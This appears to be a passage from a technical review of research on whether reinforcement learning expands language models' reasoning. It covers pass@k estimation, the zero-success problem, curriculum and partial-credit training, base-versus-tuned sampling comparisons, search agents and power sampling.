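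The decline requires at least two problems, because for a single problem 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ always rises with p. A model that always solves one problem and never solves another has a pass rate of 50% at every N. A model that solves each with probability 0.1 starts at 10% but overtakes the first model at seven attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that training made the Llama model increasingly confident in its most likely answer, although only a small share of its very confident answers were correct. When those answers were wrong, sampling again mostly returned the same mistake. Near the end of the first pass through the training data, further training on the easiest problems had already begun to hurt pass@N.

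Their remedy is to train on pass@N directly. The loss is −log(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) instead of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. For N = 256, a correct answer with probability 0.001 still gets 88% of the gradient it would get under −log p. One with probability 0.05 gets almost none, because 256 draws will nearly always include it. They report better results on MATH and on a theorem-proving benchmark.

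TailSFT, described earlier, makes a similar change by skipping the examples whose loss has fallen furthest from its starting value. Skipping every example whose loss is below a fixed level would be simpler, but it would ignore how likely each response was at the start. In a simplified setting where the ideal policy is the initial model restricted to correct responses, Malladi and colleagues prove that TailSFT's filter, at its best setting, covers the ideal policy at least as well as standard fine-tuning or filtering at any fixed level. Finding the best setting requires knowing the ideal policy, so the theorem supports this type of filter more than any particular use of it.

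TailSFT's relative filter did slightly worse than the simpler filters on a path-finding task with eight valid paths per graph. Every prompt in that task had about the same starting loss, so comparing against it added only noise. All the filters, including TailSFT's, beat standard fine-tuning at pass@8 and lost to it at pass@1.

On OLMo-3 7B, TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. The largest gain was from 24% to 41%, on a benchmark about predicting a program's output. To predict where the method will help, Malladi and colleagues take the problems that the initial model solves sometimes but not almost always, and compare how much pass@16 standard fine-tuning loses and gains on them. The losses were larger in 11 combinations. TailSFT improved pass@16 on the same problems in ten of those combinations and left it essentially unchanged in the other.

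The more important test is performance after reinforcement learning. On MBPP+, the TailSFT model had started slightly behind standard fine-tuning in pass@1, but after the same GRPO training, with four responses per problem, it reached 73.5% against 69.6%. TailSFT led in all five such comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The model with better coverage was therefore a better starting point for reinforcement learning, even when its initial pass@1 was lower.

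### The zero-success problem

Reinforcement learning benefits from better coverage because it learns from the model's own successful responses. GRPO computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the rewards. The update then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. If all responses fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

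More samples don't remove the difficulty as long as successes remain rare. If p is the probability of a correct response, the gradient of p is

∇p = p × (the average of ∇log π(y|x) over correct responses y).

When the probability p of sampling a correct response is zero, there is no training signal. When p is one in a million, the average signal is a million times weaker than the signal from correct responses alone. In practice, this signal comes as occasional large updates, since a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. Training is therefore slow mostly because it has to wait for a first success.

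Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied this problem with tasks adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They turned the game into a programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept the tapes that contain a given sequence of colours and reject all others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

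Even after 12,800 failures in a row, the average success rate could be as high as about 1 in 4,300. Sun and colleagues drew 768 responses per training step, 16 for each of 48 prompts, so at that rate a success would appear every five or six steps. But GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward made no progress, which suggests the true rate was much lower.

Sun and colleagues succeeded by starting with partial credit. Each puzzle comes with several test cases, and for about 100 steps they rewarded each program for the share of cases it passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every case. They then switched back to the right-or-wrong reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a jump after a long plateau grokking.

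This result puts a lower limit on how far the tuned policy had moved from its base. In the earlier inequality π(S) ≤ M × π₀(S) + Cov_M, if S is the set of correct programs, then π(S) is close to 1 and π₀(S) is at most 1 in 4,300, so Cov_1000 is at least about 0.77. This means that at least three quarters of the tuned model's outputs on these puzzles were over a thousand times less likely under the base model. Unlike with the likelihood measurements on long texts, a change of wording alone can't explain this limit, because S contains every program that works.

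### How training gets past the first success

Best-of-N always samples from the same distribution, whereas reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes with every update. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. If only a complete solution is rewarded, the base model needs ten billion attempts on average. If each correct step earns some reward, training can make the steps reliable one at a time, and each new step succeeds about once in ten attempts when training reaches it. The final density ratio can still be as large as ten billion, the product of ten factors of ten, as the chain rule for coverage allows.

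Pan and colleagues describe the same contrast as one between an outcome reward, which arrives only at the last token, and step-level rewards, which arrive at the end of each reasoning step. Partial credit is extra information that the base model did not have in its 128 attempts at each puzzle. In the ten-step example, someone with the same step-by-step check could also resample each step from the base model until it was right, which would take about a hundred attempts. The puzzles therefore show only what ordinary repeated sampling misses, and a search guided by partial credit might miss less.

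Easier problems can serve the same purpose as partial credit. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems about zoos, schools and similar settings. Each problem is built on a graph of dependent quantities, so the number of arithmetic operations determines its difficulty. They counted a response as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

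Pretraining used problems with 2 to 10 operations. GRPO then trained copies of the model, each on one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 on new problems of that size and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Gains in pass@128 reached 42 percentage points.

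Zhang and colleagues conclude that gains in pass@128 require two conditions. Pretraining must not have covered the task so heavily that there is little left to gain, and the training problems must lie at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The first condition matters partly because the base model already solved nearly all the 2–10 problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 could barely rise. The second matters because of the zero-success problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves in k, and repeating the selection as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* applies a similar idea to full-sized models.

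The model improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations without training on any problems of that size. The same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, so an update that makes the model better at keeping track of 12 quantities can also help it keep track of 18. Malladi and colleagues similarly argue that when a training set is mixed, success on easier prompts may carry over to prompts that offer no training signal at first.

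However, the base model needs some exposure to a setting in pretraining before its skills can transfer there. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting and a varying number of two-operation problems in a second. They then used reinforcement learning on both settings equally, with up to 20 operations. The models failed to transfer their skills to the second setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. If these shares count tokens, 1% of the 10 billion used in pretraining is around 100 million, which is small only relative to the total.

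Mid-training can also give a model the initial ability that reinforcement learning builds on. Zhang and colleagues held total computation fixed and found that using some of it for mid-training on problems at the edge of the model's competence, before reinforcement learning, raised performance on the hardest problems by 10.8% compared with reinforcement learning alone.

### Combining skills the model already has

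According to *Select and Improve* (2026), Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a base model a new skill by combining old ones, provided that the model already has the separate skills. For example, a model that can compute f(x) and g(x), but almost never f(g(x)), can learn the combination.

*Select and Improve* uses problems that chain together several calculations in finite-field arithmetic, where each part needs the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but none when it had included only single calculations, even though the model could do each part. A possible reason is that this model had no successes on three-part chains to reinforce. If so, starting reinforcement learning on two-part chains might have given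 a different result.

The choice of training problems matters too. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach pairs of mathematical skills separately, with no examples that combined them. Models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

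Even when models learn to combine skills, they may handle some combinations better than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and produced solutions with tree shapes that training had not included. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on trees with most of the calculations on the right-hand side.

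### How far the results apply to large models

The zero-success problem follows from the algebra of the update, so it affects a model of any size that learns only from right-or-wrong rewards on its own samples. The thresholds in these experiments are much less likely to carry over to larger models. A model with 100 million parameters trained only on arithmetic word problems may need a 1% seed where a large model, with related skills from many subjects, needs far less. A large model's pretraining data may also include something similar to almost any task, which would make a success rate of exactly zero rarer.

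Zhang and colleagues think their two conditions explain why published studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities. Studies of standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining covers well, tend to find no gain at large k, while studies of unfamiliar puzzles find large gains. The explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but testing it on a commercial model would require knowing what its pretraining data contained.

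Sun and colleagues come closer to ordinary practice because they started from a released model with four billion parameters, and they saw similar jumps with other model families and sizes. Their method still needs a reward for partial progress. Test cases provide this easily for programs, but grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes much more work. The trained models generalised well to harder versions of a task and to new combinations of its parts, but poorly to problems that called for a different kind of solution.

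*Composition-RL* (2026) supports the results on combining skills at larger model sizes. It joined existing problems into chains, so that the answer to one was needed for the next, and trained models with 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters on chains of two. On chains of three, the smallest model averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems, and the largest averaged 78%, compared with 58%. The models trained on the original problems already solved many of these three-problem chains, so the gain may largely be more reliable answers to problems they would have solved with a few more samples.

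## Repeated-sampling comparisons of base and tuned models

Researchers rarely know what a large released model saw in training, so they can't repeat the controlled experiments on it. Instead, they draw many responses from a base model and its tuned version, and count the problems that each solves at least once. If the base model solves everything the tuned one does, tuning has mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. If some problems are solved only by the tuned model, the base model may be unable to solve them, or the researchers may have drawn too few samples.

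### Estimating pass@k, and what a run of failures shows

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw k responses to a problem and check whether any is correct. That gives a single yes or no, which is noisy. The usual method draws a larger number n of responses, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k responses that contain no correct one. Suppose two of ten responses are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five responses, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

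This estimator is unbiased because it averages over every set of five draws from the ten, and each set is a fair trial of five attempts. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ would give 0.67, but that method underestimates on average.

When k = n, the samples form only one group, so the estimate is again a single yes or no. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve matters most in this debate but is usually the least precise.

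If a model fails k times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3/k, which doesn't mean it is zero. For 8,192 failures, Wu and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.00037, or one success in about 2,700 attempts. For 64 failures, the limit is 4.6%. When a problem's success rate is exactly 1/k, at least one of k attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, so two evaluations of the same model would disagree about that problem nearly half the time. Some problems will therefore seem gained or lost even when two models are identical, though the gains and losses should then roughly balance.

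### Where the curves cross

Much of the current debate goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on three kinds of task.

| Task | Base models | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
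| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The largest k, or number of attempts per problem, was typically 128, 256 or 1,024. It was 1,024 for the small AIME and AMC sets, which have 30 and 40 problems.

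The tuned models scored higher at k = 1. In the main mathematics comparisons, the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two tuned models known for their AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that benchmark but eventually fell behind. Programming and visual tasks showed similar curves.

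Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from the competition maths dataset Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others. The table gives their GRPO results as percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems | pass@256, MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
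| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the tuned model was level with its base on the test problems at k = 256 and slightly ahead on MATH500. Models tuned with each of the six algorithms compared beat the base on MATH500 at that k, and three were also marginally ahead on the Omni-MATH test set. So the base model doesn't always solve more problems within 256 attempts. The tuned model fell clearly behind with further training, which raised accuracy by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. By step 450, it solved about 43 fewer test problems than its base within 256 attempts.

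They tried several remedies. Drawing 32 responses per problem in training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the tuned model. Adding a small KL penalty, which might be expected to keep the model close to its base, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Raising the tuned model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped a little. The tuned model's narrower output therefore explains only part of the loss in pass@k at large k.

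### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model solved the same problems as the tuned model, since it could match or exceed the tuned model's total by solving different ones. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the tuned model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

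In a smaller check, reported in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

On average, the base model solved 78% of the 29 problems within eight attempts and 97% within 32, and by 64 attempts it had solved them all. However, these are school problems, and the selection required only that one particular response was wrong. The base model answered them correctly in almost a quarter of single attempts, so hardly any can have been near the limit of its ability. We can therefore infer little from this result about problems that the base model solves only once in a thousand attempts.

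Du and colleagues also found that answer format accounted for much of the early improvement. In a short training run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% when the grader required the answer in a particular wrapper, but rose much less when the grader ignored the wrapper. A base model that reaches the right answer but formats it wrongly will therefore seem unable to solve the problem.

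Yue and colleagues measured perplexity to test whether the base model could have written the tuned model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.8. They used 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. The perplexities the base model assigned to the tuned model's responses fell in the lower part of the range it assigned to its own responses. They conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses, and that tuned models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution.

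That claim is stronger than the measurement supports, because a per-token average under one model does not determine the likelihood ratio between two. In the earlier 500-token example, the base perplexity is only 1.11 even though the density ratio is 59,000, and the trajectory likelihoods of agents gave far larger ratios. The perplexity result does show that the tuned model's text consists of steps that are likely under the base model, at least on two problems.

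Distillation, or fine-tuning on another model's answers, had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve was well above the base model's throughout. This is consistent with the zero-success problem, because DeepSeek-R1 supplies solutions that the smaller model doesn't have to find by sampling.

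Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO. On five benchmarks with 256 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model solved 97 questions that the base model did not, and failed 46 that the base model solved. For the DAPO model, these numbers were 45 and 110. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead at one attempt (41% against 36%) but behind at 256 (55% against 67%).

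### Questions kept, gained and lost

A model can gain ten problems and lose ten others without changing its total, so Wu and colleagues put every question into one of four categories: preservation (both models solve it), expansion (only the tuned model does), shrinkage (only the base model does), or out of support (neither does). They used far more attempts than Yue and colleagues: 4,096 or 8,192 per question for most mathematics benchmarks, 1,024 or 2,048 for most other subjects, and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. The OLMo comparison used 256 attempts.

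| Tuned model | Both | Only tuned | Only base | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
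| Kangheng-OVR-7B (visual mathematics) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but the evidence is stronger in some rows than in others. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 48 to 175 would almost never occur, while one as uneven as 16 to 23 would occur about a third of the time. The losses are convincing for the ProRL models and for Skywork, and very small at 14 billion parameters. Every model except the OLMo model still solved at least 93% of the questions its base model solved.

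The full curves are more informative than the categories. They come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates.

| Puzzle | Attempts | Base | ProRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice probabilities | 64 | 20% | 100% |
| | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-node graph | 1 | 0% | 88% |
| | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 512 | 22% | 34% |
| | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 1 | 14% | 84% |
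| | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

On the dice puzzles, tuning appears to greatly expand what the model can solve at 64 attempts, but the expansion is gone at 8,192. Wu and colleagues count the 20-node graphs as expansion, although the base model's curve was still climbing steeply where they stopped sampling. Boxnet, whose answers are structured lists, is a better candidate for expansion. The base model needed 16,384 attempts to match what ProRL did in 512, and the gap between the curves never closed in that range. On family relationships, ProRL hardly improved after the second attempt, and the base model overtook it.

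Wu and colleagues prove that the exact optimum for a right-or-wrong reward can't lower expected pass@k at any k. The losses in pass@k after training on successes must therefore come from the ways described earlier in which actual training departs from that optimum.

Answers become less varied after tuning. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question and computed the entropy of the final answers, which is higher when responses spread over more answers. For ProRL, average entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, equivalent to going from about 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. However, the model's uncertainty about individual tokens rose slightly, so its wording varied more even though it reached fewer distinct conclusions.

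### Lucky answers

Less varied answers also produce fewer lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one about 12% of the time in 128 attempts, 64% of the time in 1,024, and almost always in 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that the ProRL base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for ProRL itself. Grading only the final number doesn't show how much of either score comes from reasoning. If tuning makes a model's wrong answers less varied, the model will lose some lucky hits, and this will look like lost ability in the comparison.

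Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems that each model solved, those with an average accuracy below 5%.

| Benchmark | Base: problems with a valid solution | Tuned: problems with a valid solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after removing guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME, they first removed problems that the model sometimes got right without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and they set aside one ambiguous case for the base model. The result is good evidence that base models sometimes reach rare correct answers through reasoning, but it comes from few problems, with far fewer than 8,192 attempts.

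*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. According to Wu and colleagues, RLVR showed a stronger effect on correct reasoning by this standard than ordinary pass@k suggests. CoT-Pass@K measures the right thing, but a person or model has to judge each chain of thought. With thousands of attempts per problem, a judge that wrongly accepts one bad argument in a thousand would again count some correct answers reached by luck.

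Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. On the three programming sets in Wu and colleagues' evaluation, ProRL version 1 gained 16 problems and lost 37, a net loss that luck can't easily explain. AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained 7 and lost 9, which is no clear change. The smallest model seems to have lost some real ability, while for larger models, much of the base model's advantage at very large k may come from guessing.

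### Unequal budgets, leaked problems and impractical k

Base and tuned models can generate different amounts of text in the same number of attempts. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, DAPO-32B generated about 5,000 tokens per response and its base model about 1,400, so giving both the same number of tokens would allow the base model 3.5 times as many attempts, which would help it further. ProRL shortened responses from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500. Matching tokens there would cut the base model's attempts by around 40%, which matters little on a curve that spans thousands of attempts.

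Prompts and answer formats can be just as unequal. ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym, so it had learned the notation the checker accepted, whereas the base model often gave a correct fraction or list in the wrong notation. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more notations. The original evaluation of ProRL had not done this, so part of any gap in its results could come from format.

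The base model's pretraining data may also have included the benchmark problems. A memorised answer that appears once in several hundred attempts would raise the base model's pass@k without any reasoning. The tuned model starts with the same memorised answers but may lose the rarer ones. Problems with known release dates offer a partial test. The LiveCodeBench problems in Yue and colleagues' study first appeared between August 2024 and January 2025, so the older base models are unlikely to have been trained on most of them, yet the base models still caught up with the tuned ones. AIME 2025 took place after DeepSeek had released the model from which ProRL was trained. ProRL gained two problems and lost four on that exam, too few to support a conclusion. Leaked problems could inflate the base scores on older benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH500, but they don't seem to explain the whole pattern.

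Sampling at these values of k is impractical for ordinary users. At 1,400 tokens per response, 1,024 attempts take about 1.5 million tokens per problem, compared with 5,000 for one answer from DAPO-32B, and the user would still need a way to recognise the correct response among the failures. Yue and colleagues accept this and use pass@k only to find out what a model can do at all. Results at small k, where the tuned model wins, matter for choosing a product, while results at large k are relevant to whether the base model can produce a behaviour.

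### Whether longer training changes the result

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the main counterexample in this literature. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that base models keep up only in specialised areas where they are already well trained, and that RLVR can considerably expand a model's abilities elsewhere. Their method keeps GRPO exploring over a long run. It includes a KL penalty and periodically replaces the model from which the penalty measures the policy's distance, so the policy can keep changing.

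The evaluation by Wu and colleagues supports a weaker version of this claim. ProRL version 2 solved 39 questions outside mathematics and 9 within it that its base model never solved at the same sampling budget. These questions made up 3.6% of its successes outside mathematics and 0.7% within it, which fits the idea that tuning gains less in subjects that are already well covered. But outside mathematics, it also failed to solve 113 questions that the base model solved, more than the 39 it gained.

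Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to explain both findings with a single process. They consider a model that chooses one token, and calculate how an average update changes each token's score. Their formula simplifies to

expected change in the score of token v = η × π(v) × [A(v) − Ā],

where η is the learning rate, A(v) is the advantage of choosing v, and Ā is the average advantage over the model's own choices. The factor π(v) is there because the model learns only from tokens it samples. A token with probability 0.5 moves 500 times as far as one with probability 0.001 that is just as much better than average.

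Suppose a model can open its answer in three ways.

| Opening | Probability | Chance of a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 0.9 | 70% |
| Poor | 0.099 | 20% |
| Rare | 0.001 | 90% |

The rare opening is the best, yet the average update makes it less likely. Its score barely moves, while the score of the usual opening rises, which lowers the probability of the other two. Coverage shrinks during this exploitation stage. Once the poor opening has almost disappeared, the average success rate is close to 70%, and the usual opening is no longer much better than average. The rare one is still better than average, so its probability grows each time the model samples it. Yao and colleagues call this the exploration stage and expect it to expand what the model can do.

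In this example, the recovery is almost a hundred times slower than the decline, even if the rare opening still has probability 0.001 when the recovery starts. With eight samples per visit, that opening appears in fewer than one visit in a hundred. The theory therefore allows long training to help, but it does not establish that any practical run will be long enough.

Ordinary recipes show little sign of a second stage so far. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 on the test set was still falling at step 450. Wu and colleagues followed a 300-step DAPO run and found that pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva it rose slightly at some checkpoints but ended below its starting point. These runs may have been too short, but training longer is not a remedy by itself. Yao and colleagues suggest updating only on responses that score below their group's average,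 which makes failures less likely without concentrating probability on the successes the model already has. They report that this keeps most of the base model's diversity and reaches competitive accuracy.

### Training aimed at rare successes

Other researchers change what the model trains on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* samples the current model up to 256 times per problem and sorts the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer takes. The researchers then pick ten that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve within 256. A stronger model writes solutions to these twenty, and the current model trains on them briefly before GRPO continues on a wider range of problems. They repeat the cycle three times.

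Using only about sixty outside solutions, the method raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is much larger than any expansion in Wu and colleagues' table, but it can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The outside solutions add a little distillation where the model has no successes to reinforce, and distillation was already known to raise the whole pass@k curve. Also, ten points on a 30-problem AIME set is only three problems, and the scores depend on final answers.

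Another method uses only the model's own samples but changes how much credit each success gets. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train for max@K, the expected best reward among K samples, which equals pass@K when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The natural advantage of a response is the average best reward in groups of K that include it, minus the same average for groups that leave it out.

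With four samples and K = 2, if only one response is correct, every pair that includes it succeeds and every pair without it fails, so that response has an advantage of 1. If two are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1/3, because two of the three pairs without it still succeed. If three are correct, each correct response has an advantage of zero. The model therefore learns most from problems it seldom solves, and training stops reinforcing correct responses to problems it solves often.

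Takashiro and colleagues calculate these advantages so that they sum to zero within every group. This reduced the variance of the updates by 77% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct compared with PKPO, an earlier method with the same aim. Average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks was 5.2% higher than PKPO's on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher on the Llama model. Because these gains are over another training method, they don't show that the trained models solve problems their base models can't. The method also still gets no signal from a problem with no correct sample.

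### Agents that can search

In all these comparisons, each attempt is a single response written without tools. An agent that uses tools is also limited by how many times it may act and read the result. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction.

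The number of searches allowed per attempt matters for questions such as the nationality of a certain film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, many repeated attempts may never produce the answer unless the model happens to know or guess it.

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question. Zhai and colleagues trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and fine-tuned another on expert solutions to the same 200. The table shows how many of the 100 test questions of each kind each model solved within 64 attempts, with up to five rounds per attempt.

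| Questions | Base | Fine-tuned | GRPO | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO agent and the base model performed almost equally well with one attempt, and the GRPO agent's lead grew as attempts increased. This reverses the usual pattern in mathematics, where the tuned model starts ahead and the base model catches up. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do when a task requires chained steps.

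The direction differs from that for single-response mathematics, but the evidence for a difference is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives 10 to 2, which would happen about 4% of the time. The sample of 64 attempts is also small. A question that the base model failed 64 times could still have a 4% success rate, and on the dice puzzles an 80-point gap at 64 attempts had vanished by 8,192. ProRL also found a lasting gap on Boxnet with single responses, so such gaps are not limited to agents.

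The fine-tuned agent did worse than its base on dependent searches, losing seven questions and gaining three, although distillation had raised coverage in mathematics. Training on two hundred expert solutions may teach a model a fixed routine but not when to depart from it. The GRPO agent learned from its own attempts, and Zhai and colleagues attribute its improvement mainly to better use of what it retrieved, with little change in what it searched for. They describe this as a shift of probability towards strategies the base model already had. If so, its new successes were probably rare but possible for the base model, and running the base model for several thousand attempts on the ten gained questions would test this directly.

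## Changing how the base model is sampled

All the comparisons so far sampled the base model one token at a time from its own predictions, sometimes with a lower temperature or a top-p filter. Other sampling procedures can change the same model's outputs a great deal. Some need only the base model's probabilities, while others take something from the tuned policy, such as a few of its tokens or its usual opening words. If a procedure that uses the tuned policy succeeds, the base model can produce the behaviour with help, but someone with only the base model might still never find it.

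### Raising the base model's probabilities to a power

Power sampling needs only the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model's likeliest reasoning likelier still. If so, sampling could do the same directly, without training, a reward or an answer checker. They propose drawing whole responses from

π_α(y|x) = π₀(y|x)^α / Z_α(x), with α above 1,

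where Z_α(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x)^α over all responses. Most of their experiments use α = 4.

This target multiplies each response's base-model probability by π₀(y|x)^(α−1)/Z_α(x). When α is above 1, this factor is larger for responses that were already more likely, so the ranking stays the same and the ratios between their probabilities grow. In the three-response example, α = 4 raises A from 0.90 to 0.9998, cuts B from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 6,600, and cuts C from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁵. The tuned policy made C 2,000 times as likely, but any α above 1 makes the lowest-ranked response less likely. A power below 1 would make C more common (0.8% at α = 0.5), but in a real model it would also raise the probability of an enormous number of nonsensical texts.

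However, a text showing a rare behaviour can still be more likely than any other single text. Suppose one correct text has probability 0.01 and 990 wrong texts have probability 0.001 each, so the base model is right 1% of the time. Raising each probability to the power α = 4 gives the correct text a weight of 10⁻⁸ and the wrong texts a combined weight of about 10⁻⁹, which increases the success rate to 91%. Power sampling can make a rare behaviour common if the behaviour is concentrated in a few texts, each more likely than any competing text.

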